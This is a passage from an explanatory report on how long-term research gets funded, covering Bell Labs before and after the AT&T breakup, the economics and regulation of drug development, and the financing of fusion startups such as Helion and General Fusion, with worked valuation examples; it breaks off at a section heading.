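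At first, Baker's prediction looked wrong. About 7,000 employees moved to other companies or to a separate AT&T subsidiary, leaving Bell Labs with about 18,000. But Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found that the breakup caused no major change in staffing or funding. He was more worried about whether the funding would stay stable. By 1991 the budget had reached $2.9 billion, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991). Prices had risen by about half since 1981, so the budget had grown by roughly a fifth in real terms.

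The kind of research Bell Labs did changed before the amount did. In July 1990 Arno Penzias, the head of research, told his staff that the era of university-style research was over. Managers began to call the company's business units "customers", and each of the 15 laboratory directors became the contact for one of them. The research division planned to cut its physics budget and staff by 15 to 20 percent over about five years and move the money to software. Central funding still paid for more than 90 percent of research, but managers urged researchers to seek more money from the business units and elsewhere. John Rowell, who had left after the breakup, compared the old funding to a stable, predictable tax on telephone bills.

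In 1996 AT&T voluntarily split again, spinning off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies. Lucent received most of Bell Labs and its name, while about a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T. When MIT Technology Review visited Lucent in the late 1990s, the company's stock had risen 430 percent since its public offering. Since the early 1990s, about half of the researchers had worked with business units on joint projects that had timetables and milestones. But some long-term research survived. In a physics laboratory of about 140 researchers, nearly half of the efforts were aimed more than 20 years ahead, and one astronomer was mapping dark matter.

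Lucent spent roughly 1 percent of its revenue on the Labs' research, a share the National Research Council suggests might be good practice for a large equipment maker. But a budget set as a fixed percentage of revenue shrinks whenever sales do, and Lucent's sales collapsed in the telecommunications slump of the early 2000s. Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* reported that about 600 researchers remained, half as many as in 1999. The French company Alcatel merged with Lucent in 2006. By 2009, Physics Today no longer considered the Labs a center of basic research in the physical sciences.

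| Period | Bell Labs staff | Budget | Researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Almost 16,000 | $656.5 million | Not given | Physics Today |
| Early 1980s | 22,500 | $1.6 billion | About 1,200 | Time; Physics Today |
| After the 1984 breakup | About 18,000 | Not given | Not given | OTA |
| 1991 | Not given | $2.9 billion | About 1,200 | Physics Today |
| Late 1990s | About 24,000 | Not given | About 1,300 | MIT Technology Review |
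| Early 2000s | Not given | Not given | About 600 | Physics Today |

After 1984, AT&T's managers said repeatedly, and probably sincerely, that they would keep funding basic research, but they no longer had a source of money that was safe from competitors.

### Was it the monopoly?

Riordan thinks the Labs could take a long view because of the money from AT&T's monopoly, and notes that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, had monopolies or near-monopolies too. This seems to explain how the companies paid for basic research, but it explains the discoveries less convincingly. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes the Labs' early commitment to basic research as "hit-or-miss", although AT&T already had its monopoly. Clinton Davisson showed in 1927 that electrons can behave as waves, but the Labs' great period came after the Second World War.

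One thing that changed was how Bell Labs managed its researchers. Kelly hired first-rate physicists and let them choose their own methods, as long as the subject might improve communications. They could publish openly and, because funding was stable, did not have to apply for grants. Penzias later argued that this university-like freedom had developed only in the 1960s and that a closer connection to the business had produced the transistor. He was defending an unpopular reorganization, but Riordan's history partly supports him, because Bardeen's research began with an engineering problem.

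Quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, had also given physicists a way to understand solids, and few people had yet applied it to making devices. The same money spent 30 years earlier would probably have produced less. OTA cites the economist F. M. Scherer's view that the opportunities science opens up may matter more for innovation than a company's size or the structure of its market.

The role of defense money is harder to assess. Riordan thinks it helped drive the golden age of industrial laboratories. Defense work fell from 30 percent of Bell Labs' income in 1971 to 2 percent in 1976, according to OTA. But the number of researchers grew from about 1,000 in 1960 to 1,200 in 1981, according to figures from Noll that the National Research Council reproduces. This suggests that defense money wasn't paying for the science. By the mid-1970s AT&T was paying for all of the Labs' physics research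 itself. The military may have helped more by protecting AT&T's monopoly. *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents*, a post on a computer-history mailing list and so a weak source, says that the Defense Department backed AT&T's successful request in 1952 to freeze an earlier antitrust suit.

That suit ended in 1956 with a settlement that required AT&T to license its existing patents without royalties, as *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* describes. The settlement helped spread the Labs' inventions, but it could not have led to the transistor, which the Labs had invented eight years earlier.

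The research may also have paid for itself. *Variable Cost Functions and the Rate of Return to Quasi-Fixed Factors* estimates that AT&T's research and development earned a net return of 25 to 40 percent between 1947 and 1976, somewhat more than estimates for manufacturing. Even so, a competitive company may have had less reason to fund the same work. The estimate covers all research and development, most of which was ordinary product design, and a competitive company could not have counted on keeping the benefits of basic research, which might take decades to appear and might help its competitors just as much.

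Bell Labs' science remained strong after the 1984 breakup, which suggests that monopoly was not its direct cause. From 1990 to 1997, the Labs' papers in the physical sciences drew nearly 19,000 citations, the most of any institution in a count that MIT Technology Review cites. IBM came second with 13,020. Many of the researchers had joined under the monopoly, so the Labs may have owed part of this success to earlier hiring. Good managers and good physicists kept the research going for more than a decade after the license fee ended, but they could not protect it once the parent company's sales fell.

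## Why can drug developers go ten years without a sale?

Investors fund drug developers through years without a sale because the law bars every company from selling a drug before a regulator approves it, then protects the approved drug from copies for years. Unlike AT&T, which could bill telephone subscribers while Bell Labs did its research, a company developing its first drug has no customers to bill. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) puts the time needed to develop a drug at 6 to 15 years. Moderna started in 2010 and had no product on the market until regulators authorized its Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020.

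### A release gate that binds competitors too

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency evaluates the evidence and the European Commission grants approval. Shareholders gain nothing by replacing cautious managers with hasty ones, because the officials who decide receive none of the profit and the company cannot dismiss them.

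Every competitor must also run trials before selling a drug, which weakens the pressure that made even a patient owner release early in the earlier example. A company that fears a rival can hurry its trials or give up, and the rival may still win approval first with a different drug, but neither can get ahead by skipping trials.

Some of the pressure to release a drug early falls on the regulator rather than the developer. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the main trial showed the drug worked. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, then restricted coverage, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

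### How long the protection lasts

Approval would be worth little if a competitor could copy the drug immediately. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention. *Regulatory exclusivity* is a period in which the regulator may not approve a copy that relies on the original company's trials, even if no patent covers the drug. US exclusivity terms depend on whether the drug is a *small molecule*, which chemists can synthesize and which often comes as a pill, or a *biologic*, which living cells produce.

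| Protection | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 20 years from filing | 20 years from filing |
| Patent-term restoration | Up to 5 years, ending at most 14 years after approval | Up to 5 years, ending at most 15 years after first approval |
| Exclusivity for a new small molecule | 5 years | 10 years, or 11 with an important new use |
| Exclusivity for a new biologic | 12 years | 10 years, or 11 with an important new use |
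| Exclusivity for a rare-disease drug | 7 years | 10 years |
| Reward for studies in children | 6 more months | Usually 6 more months of restored patent term |

The EU's institutions agreed in December 2025 to cut the guaranteed period from ten years to nine and let companies earn extensions. The new terms apply only after a transition period.

Companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, since a competitor might otherwise file first. Much of the 20-year patent term passes before they can sell anything, but patent-term restoration gives part of it back. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, an American company can recover half the time it spent on trials and all the time the FDA spent on its review, within the limits in the table. Suppose a company files for a patent two years before its trials, spends nine years on the trials and waits one year for the review. If the patent is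 granted, it has 8 years left when the drug is approved. The company could recover 4.5 years for the trials and one for the review, but the law caps the total at 5, so the patent covers 13 years of sales. Europe's equivalent, the supplementary protection certificate, would also add five years here.

Drugs actually sell without generic competition for a similar period. IPPI (2026), a patent-policy center at the University of Akron, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that for decades the first generic has arrived roughly 13 to 14 years after launch. A generic maker does not have to repeat the original trials, only show that its version is equivalent in the body. The first to challenge a listed patent can win 180 days as the only generic on the market.

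The length of this protection is controversial. A patients' group told the committee that companies surround their drugs with "patent thickets" to delay copies. IPPI, which generally defends patents, replied that the number of patents on a drug does not predict when generics arrive. Several bills before Congress would restrict such patents. In December 2026, C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, urged Congress's leaders to leave these bills out of any year-end legislation. In Europe, *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe* found little evidence that companies need the extra years to recover their research costs. Neither side can easily prove its case, because companies rarely publish what they spent on a particular drug.

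### Deciding whether to continue

Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. After each phase, the company decides whether the next one is worth its cost, so investors don't have to commit to funding all ten years at the start.

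The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, counted how often drugs advanced between 2011 and 2020. About 52 percent of drugs in phase 1 went on to phase 2, 29 percent of those in phase 2 to phase 3, and 58 percent of those in phase 3 led to an application. Regulators approved 91 percent of the applications. A drug entering phase 1 therefore had about an 8 percent chance of approval. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* likewise puts this chance below 10 percent, and below 1 percent for a drug still in laboratory research.

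Suppose a drug would be worth $3 billion on the day it is approved, counting all its future profits. Phase 1 takes two years, phase 2 takes four, phase 3 takes three, and the review takes one. The company pays for each phase at its start and needs a return of 10.5 percent a year.

| Stage about to begin | Chance of success | Cost ($ million) | Value before paying | Value after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
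| Phase 1 | 52% | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 60 | 158 | 98 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 250 | 1,062 | 812 |
| Review | 91% | Negligible | 2,471 | 2,471 |

Working backward gives the drug's value at each stage. When the review begins, the drug is worth 0.91 × 3,000/1.105, or $2,471 million. When phase 3 begins, it is worth 0.58 × 2,471/1.105³, or $1,062 million, before subtracting the $250 million the company must pay.

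Phase 1 is barely worth starting, and an owner who needed a return of more than about 13.6 percent a year would not start it. A venture fund that wanted 25 percent would lose about $29 million in today's money if it paid all the way to approval. But the fund could pay for phase 1 alone and, if the drug passed, sell it for up to $98 million to a company that would accept 10.5 percent. This would be worth 0.52 × 98/1.25² − 25, or about $7.6 million, to the fund. An impatient investor can therefore fund the first stage of a long project if a more patient one is willing to buy it afterward.

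Stopping also becomes harder to justify as a drug advances, because the money already spent no longer affects the decision. The company should start phase 1 only if the approved drug would be worth more than about $2.4 billion, but after phase 2 succeeds, a value of $706 million is enough to justify phase 3.

### What one approved drug costs

In this example, taking a drug through all three phases costs $335 million. But the company has to start 12 or 13 drugs to get one approval, so it spends about $1.18 billion per approved drug. Including the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises the cost to $2.43 billion at 10.5 percent a year, or $1.67 billion at 5 percent.

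In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated the cost of developing a drug using confidential data from ten companies on 106 randomly selected drugs. The companies spent $1,395 million per approved drug, including spending on failures. A 10.5 percent cost of capital raised this to $2,558 million, so about 45 percent of the total was the cost of waiting.

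Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, used public data instead, including company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. Their mean estimate was $1,336 million, about half of DiMasi's, and their median was $985 million.

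The cost of capital doesn't explain the difference, since *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* shows that Wouters and colleagues also used 10.5 percent. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that DiMasi's large companies ran more expensive trials, and that his team assumed lower success rates, which adds the cost of more failures to each approval. Most of the companies in the Wouters sample were small or mid-sized. Healthcare Economist, a blog, notes that the sample also had better data on rare-disease drugs and on those with accelerated approval, which often need smaller or shorter trials. The mix of diseases also matters a great deal, since the median cost within the Wouters sample ranged from $766 million for nervous system drugs to $2,772 million for drugs for cancer and the immune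 system.

Both methods have weaknesses. LSE, the London university where Wouters worked, points out that most earlier estimates came from people with financial ties to the industry and relied on confidential data that independent researchers could not verify. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, describes DiMasi and his coauthors as industry consultants. But public data leave out more than four-fifths of the drugs and probably miss many from large companies, which rarely report spending on a single product.

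More recent estimates are closer to Wouters. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the mean cost at $173 million for a successful drug alone, $516 million with failures included, and $879 million with the cost of capital added. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimated a mean of $1.31 billion and a median of $708 million for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Capital costs raised the median by only 29 percent, and failures then more than tripled it. A typical drug evidently costs much less to develop than the mean, but a company cannot know in advance whether its drug will be typical.

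### Who pays at each stage

Venture capitalists put about $24 billion into pharmaceuticals worldwide in 2024, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, while the industry invested well over $100 billion. Venture capitalists often pay in tranches, for example when a drug passes phase 1. Unlike a tranche tied to a product launch, one tied to a trial result pays for information the company needs anyway.

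Many biotechnology companies also sell shares to the public before they have a product. Moderna raised about $600 million this way in December 2018, two years before its first product. Shareholders can judge the company by its trial results and sell their shares whenever they like, so the company can go ten years without a sale even if no shareholder stays that long.

In an alliance, a large drug company pays a small one an upfront sum, more at each milestone, and a percentage of any sales. AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million upfront in 2013 for rights to develop drugs with its technology. Large companies can afford this because they already sell drugs, and they need new ones to replace those whose patents are about to expire. In return, the large company often takes control of the later trials. It can also return the drug if its priorities change, and other investors may take that as a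 bad sign.

A company can instead sell a royalty, which is a percentage of a drug's future sales, for cash. The buyer usually gets no votes, so the founders keep control. In January 2024 the American company BridgeBio agreed to sell a 5 percent royalty on acoramidis, its heart drug, for $500 million, payable when the FDA approved the drug.

BridgeBio was also an attempt to reduce risk by pooling drugs. In *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques* (2012), Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo proposed a fund of $5 billion to $15 billion that would own many cancer drugs at once. A single drug with an 8 percent chance of success will usually leave its owner with nothing, but 150 such drugs would have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least five approvals if their results were independent. A fund that predictable could borrow from pension funds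 and insurers, which accept lower returns than venture capitalists. In the simulations, lenders earned 5 to 8 percent and shareholders 8.9 to 11.4 percent. The result depends on the drugs failing independently, but drugs that rely on the same biological theory may all fail together.

Lo helped found BridgeBio in 2015. The company placed its drugs in separate subsidiaries and listed on the stock market in 2019. It was much smaller than the proposed fund, and one drug, acoramidis, accounted for much of its value. When acoramidis missed its first goal in a phase 3 trial in December 2021, the shares lost more than 70 percent in a day. BridgeBio cut spending and sold assets but kept the trial going. The drug met its main goal at 30 months, and the FDA approved it in November 2024. The company's other assets helped it survive long enough to finish the trial, but they did little to protect shareholders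 who sold after the first result from losses.

### Why short trials attract more research

A company that can wait ten years for approval may still prefer a drug that needs only five. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, investigated whether this preference steers private research away from long projects. In their model it can, because companies may be more impatient than society as a whole, and because patents run from invention, so each extra year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales.

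Suppose that a drug takes *t* years to reach the market and stays useful indefinitely, and that everyone values each year 5 percent less than the one before. A 20-year patent then covers this share of the drug's useful life:

protected share = 1 − 0.95^(20 − *t*)

The protected share of the drug's useful life is 58 percent when the wait is 3 years and 10 percent when it is 18. If the company discounts each year by a further 5 percent, its protected years are worth 36 percent of the drug's useful life to society after the shorter wait and 4 percent after the longer one. Society also prefers to have a drug sooner, but the company's interest falls faster as the wait grows.

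Budish and colleagues took these two waits from real prostate cancer trials. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, while the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

Cancer suited the question because a company usually has to show that its drug extends patients' lives, which takes longer when patients already survive for years. The economists combined American survival records with a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, which gave them 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant organs had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent and nearly 12,000 trials, compared with about 70 percent and just over 6,000 trials for cancers that had not spread. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated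 with about 8.7 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

The economists looked at leukemias and lymphomas to test whether early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. For these blood cancers, regulators accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement such as a blood cell count that stands in for survival. Blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials than those with shorter survival. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest, which counts against the idea that they are just easier to study.

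Shorter trials appeal to governments too, so the economists compared public with private funding. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent, and the number of privately funded trials fell by 4.4 percentage points more. About 120 trials with a known funder lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them were publicly funded. All six cancer-prevention drugs approved at the time had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

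Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total if treatments for other cancers had taken as little time to develop as those for blood cancers. At $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Some of the gain would come from finishing research sooner, so the figure does not measure the loss caused by companies' preference for shorter projects.

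The study by Budish and colleagues cannot separate impatience from the effect of patents, so starting the patent at approval, one of its suggestions, might solve only part of the problem. It also had no funder data for about half of the trials. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* argues that evidence from the least developed countries contradicts the study, because companies there mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of those have high survival rates. But these cancers are also very common. Budish and colleagues adjusted for that, which a list of the most studied cancers does not do.

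Another of their suggestions, wider use of surrogates, also has critics. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that validating a surrogate takes time because it requires many trials, and that companies may use surrogates to test drugs in healthier patients, who are a larger market, instead of to finish sooner. A drug may also improve a surrogate measurement without lengthening anyone's life. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* suggests that cancer drugs, which accounted for about half of all randomized drug trials in 2017, may attract too much research because they have been so profitable. There could still be too little research on preventing cancer.

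### When the money or the market disappears

Legal protection does not keep a drug company in business. Biotechnology shares fell by more than 60 percent between early 2021 and spring 2022, and the number of American biotechnology companies going public dropped from about 100 in 2021 to about 20 in 2022. Many companies laid off staff and abandoned research.

A shortage of money can also change who controls a company. Suppose the company in the example has passed phase 1 and needs $60 million for phase 2. If investors value it at $98 million before they pay, it must sell them 38 percent of its shares. If a market slump halves that value, it must sell them 55 percent, and the founders lose their majority even though nothing about the drug has changed.

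Companies also drop drugs that might work. John Arrowsmith studied phase 2 failures from 2008 to 2010 and found that companies cited strategy, rather than safety or a lack of effect, for 29 percent of the failures they explained. Around 1990, Pfizer stopped funding research on GLP-1, a hormone that lowers blood sugar. Jeffrey Flier, a scientist on the project, later recalled that the company saw no market for an injectable diabetes drug other than insulin. Semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug from the foundation-controlled company Novo Nordisk, had sales of more than $21 billion in 2024.

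Sometimes another company takes over the drug. In 2022 Roivant, which, like BridgeBio, owns many drugs through subsidiaries, formed a company with Pfizer to develop one of Pfizer's antibodies for bowel disease. The next year, Roche agreed to buy that company for $7.1 billion. Patents make this easier because the new owner gets the rest of the patent term.

### Medicare negotiation and the value of later years

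Kydland and Prescott's patent problem applies to drug prices too, since investors who expect lower prices later will fund fewer new drugs. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs without generic competition. According to KFF, a health-policy organization, the lower price can take effect about 9 years after approval for a small molecule and 13 years for a biologic. The industry calls the difference a "pill penalty".

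Suppose the $3 billion drug earns equal profits for 13 years before generics arrive, and Medicare price negotiation halves its profit in the last four. The approved drug loses only about 9 percent of its value, because those years are far away. But the project's value at the start of phase 1 falls from $17 million to about $9 million, because the trials cost just as much. If the drug were a biologic, it would lose nothing. The real loss could be smaller, since the negotiated price applies only to Medicare patients, or larger, since many drugs sell best in their later years.

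The evidence on actual investment is less clear. A study reported by Becaris Publishing found that investment in small molecules for people of Medicare age was declining, and predicted that waiting 13 years for both kinds of drug would raise approvals for this group by 21 percent. But general financing conditions could also explain a decline over two years.

The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would give small molecules the same terms as biologics. Axios (2025) reported a preliminary official estimate that this would cost about $10 billion over a decade. Patients For Affordable Drugs Now (2025), which opposes the bill, argues that it would have excluded more than half of the drugs selected for negotiation so far. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 832 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill as in committee. Drug companies won a smaller change in July 2025, when a new law widened the exemption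 for rare-disease drugs, reducing expected savings by nearly $5 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Big Beautiful Bill narrows CMS drug price negotiation authority*.

Medicare's drug price negotiation program has grown. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and 15 more will follow in January 2027. *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028* (McCrear, 2026) reports that the government expects the latest prices to save 45 percent, or $9.2 billion. Two medicines, Xeljanz and Xolair, were exempt from negotiation because competing versions had reached the market, and a court order blocked a negotiated price for Botox. *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that Medicare's administrators moved in November to write the program into formal regulations, despite repeated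 lawsuits from the industry.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that negotiation could expand. It also describes support in both parties for tying some American prices to the lowest in other rich countries. A drug that enters phase 1 now and takes ten years to win approval would reach its ninth year on the market in about 2045, so its investors have to guess what several future Congresses will do.

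## How do fusion companies raise billions with no power to sell?

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Dozens of companies want to generate electricity this way, but none has a working plant. We can therefore learn from them how an organization funds a long delay, but not whether it would keep a working product off the market.

### Getting more energy out than goes in

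To make money, a fusion plant must produce more electricity than it consumes, run reliably for years and sell its power at a competitive price. Engineers assess its electricity balance partly by *fusion gain*, the energy the fuel releases divided by the energy that heats it. The gain must be well above 1 because heaters and turbines waste energy. Suppose a plant's heaters draw 25 megawatts (MW) of electricity to put 10 MW of heat into the fuel. If its turbine turns 40 percent of all the heat, including the heat from the heaters, into electricity, the plant needs a gain of about 5.3 to run its own heaters. At a gain of 10, it has 19 MW left for pumps, cooling and customers. No fusion startup had reached breakeven by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*.

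### Who has paid so far

*Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (World Nuclear News, 2026) covers the latest annual survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group. In the year to July 2026, 56 companies raised $4.48 billion, up from $2.64 billion the year before, bringing the total to $14.24 billion. These figures include some public money. Private investment alone had passed $13 billion by June, according to a count cited by The Next Web, and large deals have since taken it above $14 billion. Totals also depend on which companies are included. A report covering 77 companies, described in the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025), had already put the total at about $15.2 billion by September 2025.

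| Company | Total raised | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | $4 billion | August 2026 |
| TAE Technologies | $1.79 billion | June 2026 |
| Helion | $1.5 billion | June 2026 |
| Pacific Fusion | About $1 billion | June 2026 |
| Shine Technologies | About $1 billion | June 2026 |

Some of these investors can wait a long time. Commonwealth, which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, told World Nuclear News that its backers include pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings (*Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

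Venture funds have less time, but as in biotechnology, they can profit before a plant exists by selling their shares to a later investor who values the company more highly. Helion was worth $5.425 billion after it raised $425 million in January 2025. Helion (2026) put its value at $15.5 billion in June 2026, after it raised another $465 million. Unless the company issued many other shares in between, a stake bought in January 2025 was then worth about 2.8 times as much on paper, although Helion had still sold no electricity.

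A rising valuation also helps founders keep control, while a falling one can cause a drug company's founders to lose it. Investors got 7.8 percent of Helion for the $425 million but only 3 percent for the $465 million.

The industry will need far more money. 第一财经's *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化* (2026), which covers the survey, says that 67 percent of companies called funding their main short-term challenge and that companies needed an average of $2.7 billion each to reach commercial power. If that average held for all 56, they would need about $151 billion, more than ten times what they have raised, and most of them probably won't get it.

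### Helion's $2.2 billion round

Helion's 2021 funding round is the clearest example of milestone funding in fusion. That November, the company announced that it had raised $500 million, with "the opportunity for an additional $1.7 billion" if it met key performance milestones (Helion, 2021). The $500 million would pay for Polaris, its seventh prototype, which Helion expected to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was then Helion's chairman, supplied $375 million, according to Goodwin's *Helion Completes $500 Million Series E Financing* (2021). Because he invested his own money, no outside fund could set him a deadline.

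Helion received only $500 million of the $2.2 billion up front, or 23 percent. Suppose the investors thought it had a 30 percent chance of meeting its milestones. If they had paid everything at once, they would have risked $2.2 billion. By paying in tranches, they risked $500 million at first and could expect to pay a total of $500 million + 0.30 × $1,700 million = $1.01 billion. If the terms obliged them to pay, Helion would still get the other $1.7 billion in a market slump if it met its milestones. But Helion did not publish the milestones or the share price, and the word "opportunity" leaves it unclear whether investors could refuse to pay.

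Helion had not demonstrated net electricity by the end of 2024, and its later announcements suggest that it never received most of the conditional money. Helion says it has raised $1.5 billion in total. Its 2021, 2025 and 2026 rounds account for $1.39 billion of that, which leaves about $110 million for all other funding, including any conditional money and everything it raised before 2021.

The missed date did not stop the research, because other investors provided the money at a higher share price. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reports that Helion raised another $35 million in September 2026, despite doubts about its schedule. Withholding a tranche can end a company's years of research without a product only if the company cannot raise money elsewhere.

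Helion replaced "net electricity" as Polaris's goal with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", according to *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). A machine could meet the new goal while consuming far more electricity than it made. Helion said that the industry had never defined net electricity well and that the term caused confusion, though Neuhauser notes that it is in common use.

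Two physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably lose more energy than it produced. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replied that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do, which makes the dispute harder for investors to judge.

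### Selling electricity years ahead

In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a plant that Helion planned to have running by 2028. Google has similarly agreed to buy 200 MW from ARC, a 400 MW plant that Commonwealth plans to build in Virginia. Five companies in the Fusion Industry Association's survey had such a contract.

Under a power purchase agreement, the customer normally pays for electricity on delivery, so the agreement does little to cover salaries before the plant runs. The revenue can also be small relative to the company's valuation. If Helion's plant produced its planned 50 MW for 90 percent of the year and sold the power at $100 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about $39 million a year, or a quarter of one percent of Helion's valuation. The agreement mainly helps because a well-known customer makes it easier to raise money from investors. They are betting on hundreds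 of later plants, and data centers' growing need for power makes that bet look better.

Microsoft's contract also penalizes Helion if it misses the 2028 deadline, according to ImpactAlpha's *Helion Energy snags $425 million to commercialize fusion energy by 2028*. Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference in 2026 that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW in 2028. An executive expected full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030. But Siebens also said that the contract requires the plant only to connect to the grid and "begin operations" by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether beginning operations means supplying electricity. If it doesn't, Helion could avoid the penalties by connecting a plant that barely runs, and would have a reason to spend money on that instead of on fixing the design.

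### Other products and public money

Some companies sell products they developed while working on fusion. Commonwealth has built its magnets for other fusion researchers, and Shine supplies radioactive materials for medicine. TAE has one unit that makes power-control equipment for AI data centers and another that uses its particle accelerators to treat cancer, according to Trump Media (2026), which plans to merge with TAE. This income doesn't depend on whether fusion works, but a company has to divert engineers to earn it, and it has not been enough to make TAE financially secure.

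The US Energy Department's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program pays for results. In 2023 the department chose eight companies, including Commonwealth, and offered them a total of $46 million for the first 18 months. Each company agreed on milestones with the department. It does the work at its own expense and collects a fixed payment once the department confirms that it has met a milestone. NASA had used similar contracts to help SpaceX develop a cargo spacecraft.

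The program's $46 million averages less than $6 million per company. In the latest survey year, private and public funders together put almost a hundred times that total into fusion companies. The department's confirmation may be worth more than its money, since most investors cannot check a plasma measurement themselves. The program does not help a company that has run out of cash, because it pays after the work is done.

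### Promised dates and actual results

Missed dates are common in fusion, including among the best-funded companies.

| Company | What it promised | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | In 2018, breakeven in less than three years; in 2021, net electricity in 2024 | No net electricity; first plant under construction |
| Commonwealth | In 2021, net energy from its SPARC prototype in 2025 | SPARC still in assembly in August 2026; ARC due in the early 2030s |
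| General Fusion | In 2021, a demonstration plant in Britain running in 2025; in 2023, progress toward breakeven by 2026 with a smaller machine, LM26 | No British plant; LM26 far from net energy; first commercial plant due in the mid-2030s |

Helion's 2018 promise appears in SNS's *Profile on* (2025), a critical newsletter that quotes a report from that year.

These delays had very different financial effects. Commonwealth missed its date by at least a year and went on to raise more than any other fusion company. Its investors could visit a machine that was about 75 percent complete. Helion missed two dates, and its valuation almost tripled, but General Fusion nearly ran out of money. Investors evidently forgive a late result if they still believe in the company, so a fusion company's runway depends heavily on its reputation.

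Optimistic dates may also help companies raise money. Neuhauser observes that Helion reached its valuation by promising fusion years ahead of its competitors, nearly all of which aimed for the 2030s. A company that gave honest dates for the same technology might have raised less, but it would also have had less to explain in 2025.

### General Fusion's cash shortage

General Fusion, a Canadian company founded in 2002, compresses its fuel mechanically instead of using lasers or superconducting magnets. In May 2025, soon after its LM26 machine began operating, it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Greg Twinney, published an open letter appealing for investors. Existing backers put in about $22 million that summer, enough to keep the machine running but not to finish the program.

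In January 2026 General Fusion announced that it would merge with Spring Valley Acquisition Corp. III, a *special-purpose acquisition company* (SPAC), which is a listed shell that raises cash and then looks for a business to merge with. General Fusion hoped to receive up to about $335 million. The deal brought in about $150 million, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *General Fusion 成為首家上市的核融合公司* (2026). A SPAC's shareholders can ask for their money back instead of staying for the merger, and many seem to have done so.

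General Fusion became the first listed fusion company when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on July 13, 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *General Fusion begins trading on Nasdaq*). In June, its LM26 machine had heated its fuel's electrons to about 8.4 million degrees Celsius, short of the company's first target of nearly 12 million. The next target was ten times higher than the first. In October, the company announced that it had completed LM26's first major technical milestone, a result it wrote up jointly with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (General Fusion, 2026).

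The $150 million will run out before a plant is built. If the company spent $50 million a year, it would need more money by mid-2029.

### TAE and Trump Media

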